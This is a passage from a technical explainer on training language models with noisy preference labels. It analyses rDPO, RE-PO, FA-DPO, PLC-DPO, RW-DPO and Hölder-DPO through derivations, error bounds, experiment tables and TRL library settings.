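| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

As with the exact likelihood, the margin diverges when the formula gives 1 or more, which happens when q is at least 1 − ε′. In the table, assuming a flip rate of 20% instead of 10% makes the margin diverge on every pair where the better answer would win at least 87.5% of clean comparisons.

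Under the exact likelihood, the margin diverges more slowly because the loss's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so a normal training run may stop before the margin becomes extreme. Under rDPO, the average push on the margin never shrinks to zero. For p = 0.95 and an assumed rate of 20%, it is 1.10 − σ(m), which never falls below 0.10.

Guessing the flip rate too low is much safer. The margins then fall between plain DPO's and the true ones. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the result is the same as plain DPO on data with 12.5% of labels flipped.

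The corrected loss can also fail on small samples, even when ε′ is correct. If an answer has p = 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, it wins each recorded comparison with probability q = 0.74. The fitted margin is infinite whenever the answer wins at least 80% of its recorded comparisons, which happens about half the time with ten labels and about one time in ten with 100. Plain DPO's margin on the same ten labels is infinite only when all ten agree, which happens 5% of the time.

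Flip rates that vary between pairs cause both kinds of error at once. Suppose half of a dataset has no flips, the other half has 40%, and the developer correctly estimates the average as 20%. For pairs with p = 0.9, the fitted probability is 1.17 in the clean half and 0.63 in the noisy half, which average to exactly 0.9. A network that can't distinguish the halves would therefore learn the right margin, but one that can would diverge on the clean half and remain under-confident on the noisy half.

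Since the true rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε′ by cross-validation. A common measure for comparing settings is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the margin has the same sign as the label. But with many labels the sign of rDPO's margin doesn't depend on ε′, because for any ε′ below one half the fitted probability exceeds one half exactly when q does. Accuracy can show which setting trains best, but it is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. The log-likelihood of held-out labels, computed with the flip rate included, would be more informative because it depends on the size of the margins.

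### The error bound

For a log-linear policy with d parameters, trained on n labels, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by an amount of order

(√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) × √(d/n).

The main result is that, with the other factors held fixed, the error is of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n). At ε = 0, this reduces to their bound for plain DPO on clean labels, which they describe as the first of its kind.

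The other two factors can be large. The constant κ compares the spread of answers' features under the policies in the class with their spread under the reference policy. It is large if the reference policy rarely produces some kinds of answer. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all the margins that the policy class allows. If margins can reach 5 in either direction, 1/γ is about 150. The number of labels needed for a given error grows with 1/γ², so this factor alone multiplies that number by more than 22,000.

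Several assumptions lie behind the bound:

- The flip rate is constant and known.
- Clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and some policy in the class matches them exactly.
- Both answers in each pair come from the reference policy.
- The reference policy's answers vary in every direction of the feature space, and so do those in the sample. Without the sample condition, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4).
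- The parameters have a bounded norm, which also bounds the margins and so rules out the divergence described above.

For neural networks whose features change during training, the theorem on parameter error has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows, and part of that term increases with the flip rate. The proof of convergence therefore covers training the last layer of a language model but not fine-tuning the whole model.

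rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels as DPO needs clean ones to reach the same guaranteed error. The same factor appears in Im and Li's analysis of plain DPO, for getting the signs of the margins right. The correction therefore doesn't make noisy labels more informative about which answer is better, but with enough of them it also recovers the sizes of the margins, which plain DPO gets wrong however many labels it receives.

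The factor is also optimistic for clear preferences. For one pair with many labels, estimating the margin as precisely as clean labels would takes

q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)]

times as many noisy ones. This equals 1/(1 − 2ε)² only when p is one half. At p = 0.9 it is 5.9 instead of 2.8 for 20% flips, and 68 instead of 25 for 40%, since even a small number of flips hides the few comparisons that the better answer really lost.

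### The experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on reviews from the site IMDb, wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier scored them. The team kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, labelled the more positive one better, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. Every method trained on 10,000 pairs. The mean sentiment scores, out of a maximum of 1, were:

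| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO clearly wins here, but the task suits it unusually well. The flip rate was constant. Clean labels always favoured the more positive review, so p was 1 for every pair and the correct margin was infinite. rDPO pushes margins up without limit, so it couldn't overshoot. At this flip rate, plain and conservative DPO both limit margins to low values. The results include mean reward but not how far each policy moved from the reference, so we can't tell whether rDPO moved further than it needed to.

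DPO's drop to 0.72 and recovery to 0.88 suggest unstable training as well. The methods in this family shared β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. A lower β would have offset some of DPO's shrinkage, and tuning each method separately might have narrowed the gap.

The correction also helped when the team used it to train a reward model for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Mean reward was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for PPO with an ordinary reward model. Label smoothing also improved on the ordinary reward model, with a mean reward of 0.87, although in the DPO family it did slightly worse than the uncorrected method.

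The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data without adding any flips. The team tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and chose 0.1 by its accuracy on part of the test set. This is the lowest value they tried and well below the error rate of about a quarter that agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies. Because accuracy is weak evidence of the flip rate, 0.1 is better regarded as a tuned setting than as an estimate of the noise. The team used the same value for conservative DPO without a separate search.

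Language models then judged each policy's answers against the dataset's preferred ones. Llama-2-13b-chat judged the answers of GPT-2 Large, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7b. The improvements in win rate over the supervised model were:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| Conservative DPO | 18.34% | 39.16% |
| rDPO | 24.32% | 51.20% |

The order is the same for both models, but the leads over DPO are small. Chowdhury and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. All three Llama-2-7b figures would fit 166 prompts (76, 65 and 85 wins), so rDPO's lead over DPO may be as few as nine wins, which chance could easily produce. The film-review result is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but the dialogue result is only weak evidence that they hold for ordinary preference data. Later tests by other groups are better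 evidence on that question.

### Settings in the TRL library

In Hugging Face's TRL library, a developer selects rDPO by setting loss_type to "robust" and sets label_smoothing to the assumed flip rate, which must be at least 0 and less than 0.5. The default is 0, which makes the rDPO loss identical to the plain DPO loss, so changing loss_type alone has no effect.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of settings for reproducing published methods, suggests a flip rate of 0.1, β = 0.1, batches of 16 and the original learning rate of 0.001. The library's default learning rate for DPO is 0.000001, which is a more sensible starting point for a modern model, particularly because rDPO's weights don't approach zero as the margins grow.

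Because the current documentation no longer lists conservative DPO under label_smoothing, an old script for that method may now train plain DPO. The library does allow weighted sums of losses, and the algebra above gives

conservative DPO = 2(1 − ε) × DPO − (1 − 2ε) × rDPO.

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.6 for "sigmoid", the library's name for the plain DPO loss, and −0.6 for "robust". The documentation doesn't prohibit negative weights but gives no example of them, so a developer should check the combined loss on a few pairs first.

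## Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate gives the wrong correction when annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Several methods therefore estimate reliability separately for each annotator, each kind of pair or each label. All of these methods need an extra assumption, because it's impossible to tell which labels are wrong from the labels alone.

### Two unknowns, one observed probability

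Suppose one answer in a pair wins a fraction q = 0.74 of their recorded comparisons. Its probability p of winning under clean labels could be 0.9 with a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels flipped, 0.8 with ε = 0.1, or 0.74 with no flips. More labels on this pair would measure q more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct, because p and ε are not identifiable from q. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε also leaves q unchanged, so p could even be 0.1 with 80% of labels flipped. Inferring which answer is preferred therefore requires assuming that most labels are right.

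Knowing who wrote each label solves part of the problem. If annotator k flips labels at rate ε_k on every pair, the formula for q becomes

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε_k)(p − ½).

When two annotators judge the same pairs, their observed probabilities determine the ratio of their factors 1 − 2ε_k, where ε_k is annotator k's error rate. But dividing every annotator's factor by a constant and multiplying every p − ½ by the same constant, where p is the true preference probability, would leave all the observed probabilities unchanged. Knowing who gave each label therefore allows us to estimate only the annotators' relative reliability. Estimating their absolute error rates from repeated labels requires a further assumption, such as that every pair has one clearly right answer.

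Comparing pairs that share rewards can also separate p from ε. In the example with three answers, flipping 20% of the labels made B's recorded lead over C 0.152 smaller than the sum of B's lead over A and A's lead over C. Among flip rates below one half, only ε = 0.2 removes this mismatch. The evidence is weak, though, because the mismatch would reach twice its standard error only with about 2,400 labels on each of the three pairs. The inference also fails if real preferences depart slightly from the logistic curve.

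A flip model can also estimate which labels are wrong from features of the pair, such as length. Many pairs then share a few parameters. This approach works provided that the model has the right form.

Preference datasets rarely have thousands of labels per pair, so methods for language models rely mainly on generalisation. The policy learns from similar pairs which answer is probably better, and a label that contradicts the policy's prediction is suspect. The four methods below all use the policy's margin in place of the unknown clean preference, but differ in what they add.

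### RE-PO: a flip rate for each annotator

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate ε_k for each annotator using expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. Here, the hidden variable is whether a label is flipped.

The first step computes the posterior probability c that a label survived unflipped, given the policy's current margin m in the label's direction:

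c = (1 − ε_k)σ(m) / [(1 − ε_k)σ(m) + ε_kσ(−m)].

The formula is easier to read as log-odds:

log(c/(1 − c)) = m + log((1 − ε_k)/ε_k).

The log-odds that a label is correct are the policy's margin plus the log-odds that the annotator labels a pair correctly. For an annotator with a flip rate of 10%, the probability c that the label is correct is 0.9 at a margin of 0, about 0.5 at −2.2 and 0.06 at −5.

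The second step holds c fixed and updates the policy with the loss

−c log σ(m) − (1 − c) log σ(−m).

It also moves the annotator's flip rate towards the average of 1 − c over that annotator's labels. In practice, RE-PO does both for each small batch of pairs and moves the flip rate a tenth of the way each time.

The gradient weight of this loss is cσ(−m) − (1 − c)σ(m), which simplifies to c − σ(m). Substituting the formula for c gives

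c − σ(m) = (1 − 2ε_k)σ(m)σ(−m) / [(1 − ε_k)σ(m) + ε_kσ(−m)].

This is the gradient weight of the exact noisy likelihood. Because RE-PO recomputes c before every update, each step of its DPO version follows that likelihood's exact gradient. RE-PO's contribution is to learn the flip rates during training, so the developer doesn't have to fix them in advance.

The identity also implies that the weight c − σ(m) is positive whenever ε_k is below one half. This corrects Cao and colleagues' claim that a very low c turns the update towards the opposite label. At a margin of −5 and a flip rate of 10%, the weight is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for DPO, so RE-PO almost ignores the label but does not reverse it. Reversal happens only if an annotator's estimated flip rate rises above one half, and it then affects all of that annotator's labels.

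Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones if the policy already gives every pair its clean probability p. With p known, the observed win rate q determines the flip rate ε. In real training, the policy has to learn p from the same labels. For the answer that wins 74% of comparisons, p = 0.9 with 20% flips and p = 0.8 with 10% flips give the same likelihood, so the result of training depends partly on the starting value of ε.

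On MultiPref, the dataset with individual annotations, RE-PO's estimates of reliability, 1 − ε_k, for 227 annotators depended partly on the starting value. Most estimates were near 1 and some were much lower, whatever the starting value, but the main cluster moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99. This would be expected if annotators' relative reliability can be estimated from the data better than its absolute level. In a separate test on UltraFeedback prompts, without annotator identities, the starting value also affected the trained policy. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.5% when reliability started at 0.9, and about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

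Annotators with low reliability estimates may not be careless. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in MultiPref come from factors such as response length or an ambiguous prompt. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers would disagree with a policy trained on the majority's labels, so RE-PO would give that person's labels less weight.

A controlled test gives better support for the estimates. Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added known amounts of random noise to copies of UltraFeedback, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, both for a single annotator and when they added noise to only one of two annotators' labels.

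RE-PO's estimates for individual labels can also look sensible. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. The answer labelled better gave the right number, but then added more classification problems and got some of them wrong. The other answer gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 4% chance that this label was right.

Cao and colleagues had no annotator identities in their main experiments and treated all labels as coming from one annotator, which reduces RE-PO to the exact likelihood with a single learned flip rate. They also extend the method to other losses by defining the clean probability as σ(loss of the reversed label − loss of the label). For IPO, whose loss is (m − ½)², that difference is 2m, so the converted loss is logistic, like DPO's, and no longer has IPO's finite target margin. They acknowledge that the conversion can change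 the objective.

### FA-DPO: a flip rate predicted from the pair

Xu and colleagues use the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate for each pair in their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). A logistic regression predicts the rate from six features h:

ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where training learns the coefficients ω and ω₀. Two features are the average length of the answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. The other four are the average and absolute difference of the answers' log-probabilities, and of their implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues present the log-probabilities as a measure of perplexity, or how surprising a text is to the model. As written, however, they are totals over all tokens, so they largely measure length again.

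Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model using what the policy has learned early on. It then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. If the predicted flip rate exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and the policy trains on the reversed label.

All six features stay the same when the two answers swap places. The flip model can therefore learn that annotators err more often on pairs with a large difference in length, but not that they err in favour of the longer answer. No flip model of this form can represent the earlier example of annotators who reverse only the shorter answer's wins. Adding the signed difference in length as a feature would let the model represent it, but then it would be impossible to tell from the labels whether a preference for length was mistaken or genuine.

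FA-DPO learns a policy and a flip model together, but neither of its two theorems shows that learning both at once succeeds. One shows that the loss leads to the right policy if the flip model is correct. The other shows that gradient descent finds the right flip model if the policy's preferences are correct. This second result also requires a good starting point, because its proof establishes the necessary curvature only near the true coefficients.

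Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that suited it. They built a second logistic model on the same kinds of features, adjusted it to produce the desired flip rate, and reversed every pair whose predicted flip probability was at least 0.8, so the features determined exactly which pairs were flipped. To make the task harder, they gave FA-DPO only the length features. On clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, its accuracy with Pythia-1B was 67.2% at 10% flips and 70.8% at 40%, while the best of five other methods fell from 65.9% to 54.1%. The regression can therefore find predictable errors, but if flips had no relation to the features, it could at best learn their average rate.

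On a version of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with 20% of the labels flipped, skipping the warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%, depending on how often training switched between the two models. A flip model evidently starts badly when it learns from an untrained policy.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues avoid annotator identities and flip models altogether. Their method, posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO), decides how to treat each pair from its margin alone. It first standardises the margin:

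z = (m − running mean)/(running standard deviation).

It then gives the pair three scores. Apart from constants that set the starting preference for each state, they are:

- z/τ₁ for a clean label;
- −z/τ₁ for a flipped label;
- −|z|/τ₂ for a tie.

The settings τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the scores change. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1. PLC-DPO uses them to weight the DPO loss for the label, the DPO loss for the reversed label, and the tie loss log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero. It treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient, so training can't lower the loss by changing how a pair is classified.

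When the policy contradicts a label, this mixture gives the label a gradient weight of (1 − flip weight) − σ(m), where m is the margin. At a margin of −1, the gradient weight is negative once the flip weight exceeds 0.73, so the update moves the policy further from the recorded label. RE-PO never does this while the estimated flip rate is below one half.

Because PLC-DPO subtracts the running mean from each margin, it can give the flipped state a high weight even when the policy agrees with the label. As training proceeds, most margins become positive, and so does their mean. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a margin of 0.3, which indicates mild agreement with the label, becomes a standardised margin of −0.7. With the default settings and equal starting preferences, PLC-DPO then gives the flipped state a weight of 81%. In one test with 5% of labels deliberately reversed, flipped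 was the most probable state for 26% of pairs. Some of those may have been natural errors, but Cho and colleagues say that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

Two safeguards limit early mistakes. Training uses plain DPO for a warm-up period, the first 7% of updates by default, and then phases in the correction. A gate also makes the correction weaker when no state clearly dominates. If the largest of the three weights is q_max, the share of the corrected loss in the total is

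γ × ((q_max − ⅓)/(⅔))^κ,

where γ rises to 0.85 and κ is 0.8 in the default settings. Plain DPO makes up the rest.

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks:

| Version | Average win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without standardised margins | 57.5% |
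| Without the flipped state | 51.6% |
| Without warm-up and gate | 48.9% |

The last row shows the result without either safeguard, so it doesn't measure the effect of warm-up alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model and three benchmarks, removing only the warm-up gave 57.9%, close to the 58.3% with default settings. The gate may therefore matter more than the warm-up, although the two tests used different models. The first two gaps in the table are too small to mean much. These were single runs, one benchmark had only 80 prompts, and Cho and colleagues selected the benchmarks on which the trend was clearest.

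PLC-DPO responds to ties, but its tie state doesn't identify them well, and the method often treats them as suspected flips. In a test set where 30% of pairs had equal scores, the flipped state's weight separated ties from other pairs slightly better than the tie state's weight did. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.100 when most annotators called a tie and 0.081 when they agreed on a winner.

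### RW-DPO: a penalty for distrust

R3M, a forerunner of these methods published by Bukharin and colleagues in 2024, gave each pair its own adjustable error term. As Luo and colleagues describe it, this term is a shift δ added to the pair's margin, with a penalty proportional to |δ|. If the penalty is λ|δ|, minimising the loss over δ makes the shift grow whenever DPO's gradient weight would exceed λ, until the weight equals λ. This caps the influence of every label, but a flipped label keeps the capped weight however strongly the policy contradicts it. R3M's theory also requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

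Luo and colleagues replace the shift with a reliability weight w for each pair in reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO). With p = σ(m), the probability of the recorded label is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

This is the exact likelihood of the pair's label when the flip rate is 1 − w. At w = 1 the pair affects training as it would in plain DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it has the effect it would have in plain DPO with its label reversed.

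One weight per label gives the model too much freedom. Without a penalty, the best choice would be w = 1 for every label the policy agrees with and w = 0 for every label it contradicts. The loss would then be −log σ(|m|), and each update would strengthen whatever preference the policy already had. RW-DPO prevents this by charging for distrust. Writing u = −log w, the charge is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

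The penalty rises steeply at first, so labels that the policy only mildly contradicts keep a weight w of exactly 1. It stops rising at aλ, so w can reach 0 with a finite penalty when the policy strongly contradicts the label.

The algorithm starts from plain DPO and alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. Before each weight update, it divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Otherwise, it would down-weight more and more labels as the margins grow during training. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the mean, so it never down-weights a label that matches the policy's ranking. The developer sets a cut, which is the number of standard deviations by which the policy's ranking must oppose a label before the label's weight falls.

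A second setting determines whether RW-DPO can reverse a label. In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues chose values that kept every weight at or above 0.54, so RW-DPO nearly ignored the most suspicious labels but never reversed any.

### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on detecting flips that applies to every method. Suppose a developer knows a pair's true margin d, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. The only evidence is whether the label favours the better answer. An unflipped label does so with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one with probability σ(−|d|). The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse answer, and this rule errs with probability

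1/(1 + exp|d|).

The error is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at a margin of 2 and 5% at a margin of 3. When flips are less common than correct labels, a contradicted label often comes from a close comparison that the better answer happened to lose. At a flip rate of 20%, a contradicted label is more likely than not to be a flip only if |d| exceeds 1.39.

This limit is severe for ordinary data. Averaged over a dataset, the error equals the share of unflipped Bradley–Terry labels that favour the worse answer, which Aouad and colleagues measured at 33.6% in their data. If half of those labels were flipped, even the best detector, given the exact rewards, would misjudge about a third of them.

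Finding every flip is harder still. With n labels and equal margins, the expected number of mistakes is about n exp(−|d|), so margins must be larger than log n. For 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11, and at that margin the better answer loses about one clean comparison in 60,000. Luo and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds when all margins exceed log n by a fixed factor. If a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

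A method can learn the right preferences without finding every flip. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO learns them in a model where the margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. Their theorem allows a fixed fraction of flips, even if the flips depend on the features. But it requires margins that grow faster than log n, a cut that shrinks to zero and, most importantly, a first DPO fit that points in approximately the right direction. The error bound more than triples with each further round of correction, so the theorem does not show that repeated correction helps. It also does not cover the settings used for language models.

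### Flags in simulated data

In simulations with this kind of model, the developer knows which labels are flipped and can check how well the flags work. In one design, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of labels, choosing only pairs with true margins of at least 3.5. They counted a pair as flagged by PLC-DPO when its most probable state was "flipped". The angle is measured between the learned and true directions in feature space.

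| Method | Flips flagged | Clean labels flagged | Precision of flags | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 0.95 | 5.4° |
| Shifts with a proportional penalty, as in R3M | 99% | 34.5% | 0.19 | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 0.35 | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 0.91 | 5.3° |

RW-DPO's flags are far more precise than PLC-DPO's, but slightly less precise than those of trimmed logistic regression, a much simpler method that discards the labels with the worst fit. When flips could also occur on pairs with margins as small as 1.5, RW-DPO found 70% of the flipped labels with a precision of 0.83. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a developer may not have.

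When labels were flipped at random, estimating each label's reliability was barely better than using a single flip rate. The average error in the learned parameters, relative to their true size, was 0.632 for DPO, 0.385 for the exact likelihood with one tuned flip rate, and 0.381 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO had a larger advantage over the exact likelihood when no labels were flipped, because it could treat every label as reliable, whereas the tuned flip rate was always above zero. The errors were then 0.162 for DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO, and 0.311 for the exact likelihood.

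### Self-confirmation

A policy that judges labels by its own margins may confirm its own mistakes, which is the main objection to all these methods. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer whenever length and quality conflict. Their labels are then consistent with a preference for length, and DPO learns that preference. If a few careful annotators prefer a shorter, better answer, the policy contradicts their labels, and the correction removes the evidence of the policy's mistake.

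With a flip rate below one half, RE-PO pushes the policy gently towards every recorded label, so it slows the correction of the policy's mistakes but does not reinforce them. PLC-DPO can push the policy away from a correct label, as can FA-DPO and RW-DPO when they reverse one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could treat wrong labels as correct if it started from a badly misaligned model. Luo and colleagues give an example in which a minority of flips follows a consistent pattern, DPO learns that pattern, and RW-DPO stays close to it.

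In one control, Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of labels at random and measured how well PLC-DPO's flip weight ranked reversed pairs above unmodified ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random reversed pair gets a higher flip weight than a random unmodified pair, so guessing gives 0.5. PLC-DPO scored 0.731. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the score only to 0.734. Only 1.9% of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training, when the policy is least reliable.

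Another control used 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. The flip weight therefore reflected more than errors specific to the policy, although both models could still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

These controls answer the objection for random flips, which is the easier case. Random flips mostly cancel across similar pairs, so the policy usually learns the right direction before correction starts. Cho and colleagues also tested flips concentrated on hard pairs, and there the results were much worse:

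| Share of labels flipped | Average flip weight, flipped pairs | Average flip weight, other pairs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

At flip rates of 5% and 10%, the method rated untouched labels as more likely to be wrong than flipped ones. A plausible reason is that the policy tends to favour the worse answer in hard pairs, so a flipped label agrees with its mistake. A score below 0.5 means that the weights rank flipped and untouched labels in the wrong order, although Cho and colleagues present the rising scores as a sign that the weights respond to corruption. They acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

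Luo and colleagues simulated label flips that push DPO in the wrong direction. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO reduced the angular error from 15.9° to 13.9°. With 40% flipped, the error was 58.2° for DPO and 58.6° for RW-DPO, so the correction did not help once the flips had pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

With a real language model, even random flips were hard to find. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for two epochs (passes through the data) on UltraFeedback with added flips. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and its precision was 0.24, 0.40 and 0.50 at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Flagging at random would have given a precision equal to the flip rate. In the same experiment, PLC-DPO applied as much correction to untouched pairs as to flipped ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO, because Luo and colleagues recomputed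 its weights from the final model, which had already trained on the flips twice, but used RW-DPO's weights from the second epoch of training.

A method can improve a model's answers without accurately identifying which labels are wrong. In this experiment, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had nearly equal win rates, although RW-DPO targeted its corrections much more accurately. Both also beat DPO even when Luo and colleagues had added no flips. But after training with flips, they agreed with the labels on clean held-out pairs less often than DPO did, at 62.4% for PLC-DPO and 63.0% for RW-DPO against 65.2% for DPO. Part of their benefit probably comes from restraining DPO in general, which would help whether or not the labels they treat as unreliable are wrong.

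## Losses that give less weight to contradicted labels

Hölder-DPO, ROPO and Dr. DPO change DPO's loss so that a label has less influence when the policy strongly contradicts it. They don't need a flip rate or a separate estimate of which labels are wrong. All three still use the closed-form optimal policy to write rewards as log-ratios, and the partition function still cancels, but they change the next step, where DPO fits the resulting preference probabilities to the labels by maximum likelihood.

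### How far one bad pair can move the policy

In robust statistics, the influence function measures the effect of bad data. Suppose that training on clean data gives parameters θ, and that replacing a small share ε of the data with flipped pairs gives θ(ε). The influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0, which is how fast the fitted parameters start to change as flipped pairs replace clean ones.

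When one pair has many labels, the only parameter is the margin between its two responses. If a fraction p of the labels prefer the first response, DPO fits this margin as log(p/(1 − p)). The influence of random flips on the margin, meaning its rate of change with the fraction flipped, is (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.9 this is −8.9, so flipping 1% of the labels lowers the margin by about 0.09.

For a policy with many parameters, the influence is

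−H⁻¹ × (average gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs),

where H is the curvature of the average loss on clean data. H doesn't depend on the flipped pairs, so their influence varies only with their own gradients. Each gradient is a gradient weight times the difference between two log-probability gradients. If that difference is bounded, the weight determines what happens on extreme pairs.

A loss is redescending if the influence of a flipped pair falls to zero as the pair becomes more extreme. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) let the reward of the truly better answer grow without limit, which sends the margin m in the flipped label's direction to minus infinity. They prove that DPO is not redescending, because its weight on the pair, σ(−m), rises to 1. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the weight approaches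 0.8 for conservative DPO and 1.33 for rDPO. IPO's weight grows without bound.

Their further conclusion that no earlier method redescends is too broad. The weight in the exact noisy likelihood, which they don't analyse, fades to zero. The weight in Dr. DPO does too, although they claim to prove that it doesn't.

The property is also weaker than their summary of it, which requires identical parameters even under severe noise. The influence function describes the effect of flipping a vanishingly small share of labels, and the limit applies only to pairs with extreme margins. On a pair with a true margin of 1, a flipped label keeps much of its influence under every loss in this family.

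### Hölder-DPO: replacing the KL divergence

Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the observed labels and the model's predictions. This divergence takes the logarithm of each label's predicted probability, so the loss on a single label grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Fujisawa and colleagues keep DPO's margin m and the Bradley–Terry probability σ(m), but replace the KL divergence with a Hölder divergence, which uses powers of the probability instead of its logarithm.

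Write P for the data distribution and f for the model's. For γ > 0, the part of the Hölder divergence that depends on f is

S = φ(E_P[f^γ] / E_f[f^γ]) × E_f[f^γ],

where φ is a function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ). Fujisawa and colleagues choose φ(h) = γ − (1 + γ)h, which gives

S = γ E_f[f^γ] − (1 + γ) E_P[f^γ].

This is the density power divergence, a standard tool of robust statistics since 1998. A label that the policy gives a probability near zero adds almost nothing to the last term. A flipped pair's influence is provably proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m), which is DPO's weight, σ(−m), times a factor, σ(m)^γ, that approaches zero when the policy strongly contradicts the label.

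The loss that they actually train with is different. The first term of S requires an average over the model's own distribution, and they approximate it with an average over the recorded labels. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = −(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ),

and differentiating it gives the gradient weight

γ(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ σ(−m)².

This weight also redescends. At the default γ = 2, it equals 6[σ(m)σ(−m)]², which is the same at m and −m. A flipped label therefore gets the same weight as the correct label on the same pair, whereas under DPO it gets e^m times as much.

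The default setting has another property that the paper doesn't mention. At γ = 2, the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to −1. If labels flip at a constant rate ε, the average loss on noisy data is therefore

(1 − 2ε) × (loss on clean data) − ε.

Random label flips rescale and shift the loss but do not change which policy is best. This holds for any flip rate below one half and any class of policies, so it is a much stronger guarantee against random flips than the redescending property.

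However, the loss does not account for how strong a preference is. When one pair has many labels, the net gradient always favours the majority answer, so the margin grows to infinity whether the labels split 60–40 or 99–1. This results from the approximation in the first term of S. If that term covered both possible labels of each pair, the fitted probability would equal the observed share q at every γ, and a sufficiently flexible policy would settle at the same shrunken margins as under DPO.

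Larger values of γ make the outcome depend on where the policy starts. If the better answer wins a share q of its recorded comparisons, training increases its margin only while that margin is above −log(q/(1 − q))/(γ − 2). At γ = 4 and q = 0.74, this threshold is −0.52. A policy whose margin is below the threshold will move further towards the worse answer, even though 74% of the labels are correct.

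### How Hölder-DPO flags mislabelled pairs

After training, Fujisawa and colleagues rank the pairs by σ(m), the probability that the policy gives each recorded label, and flag those at the bottom. To decide how many to flag, they scale the model's probabilities by a factor ξ. If the divergence ignores flipped pairs, the best ξ should be close to the share of clean labels. Their raw estimate of ξ never falls below 1, so they multiply it by the average of σ(m):

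estimated clean share = (mean of σ(m)) × (sum of σ(m)^γ) / (sum of σ(m)^(1+γ)).

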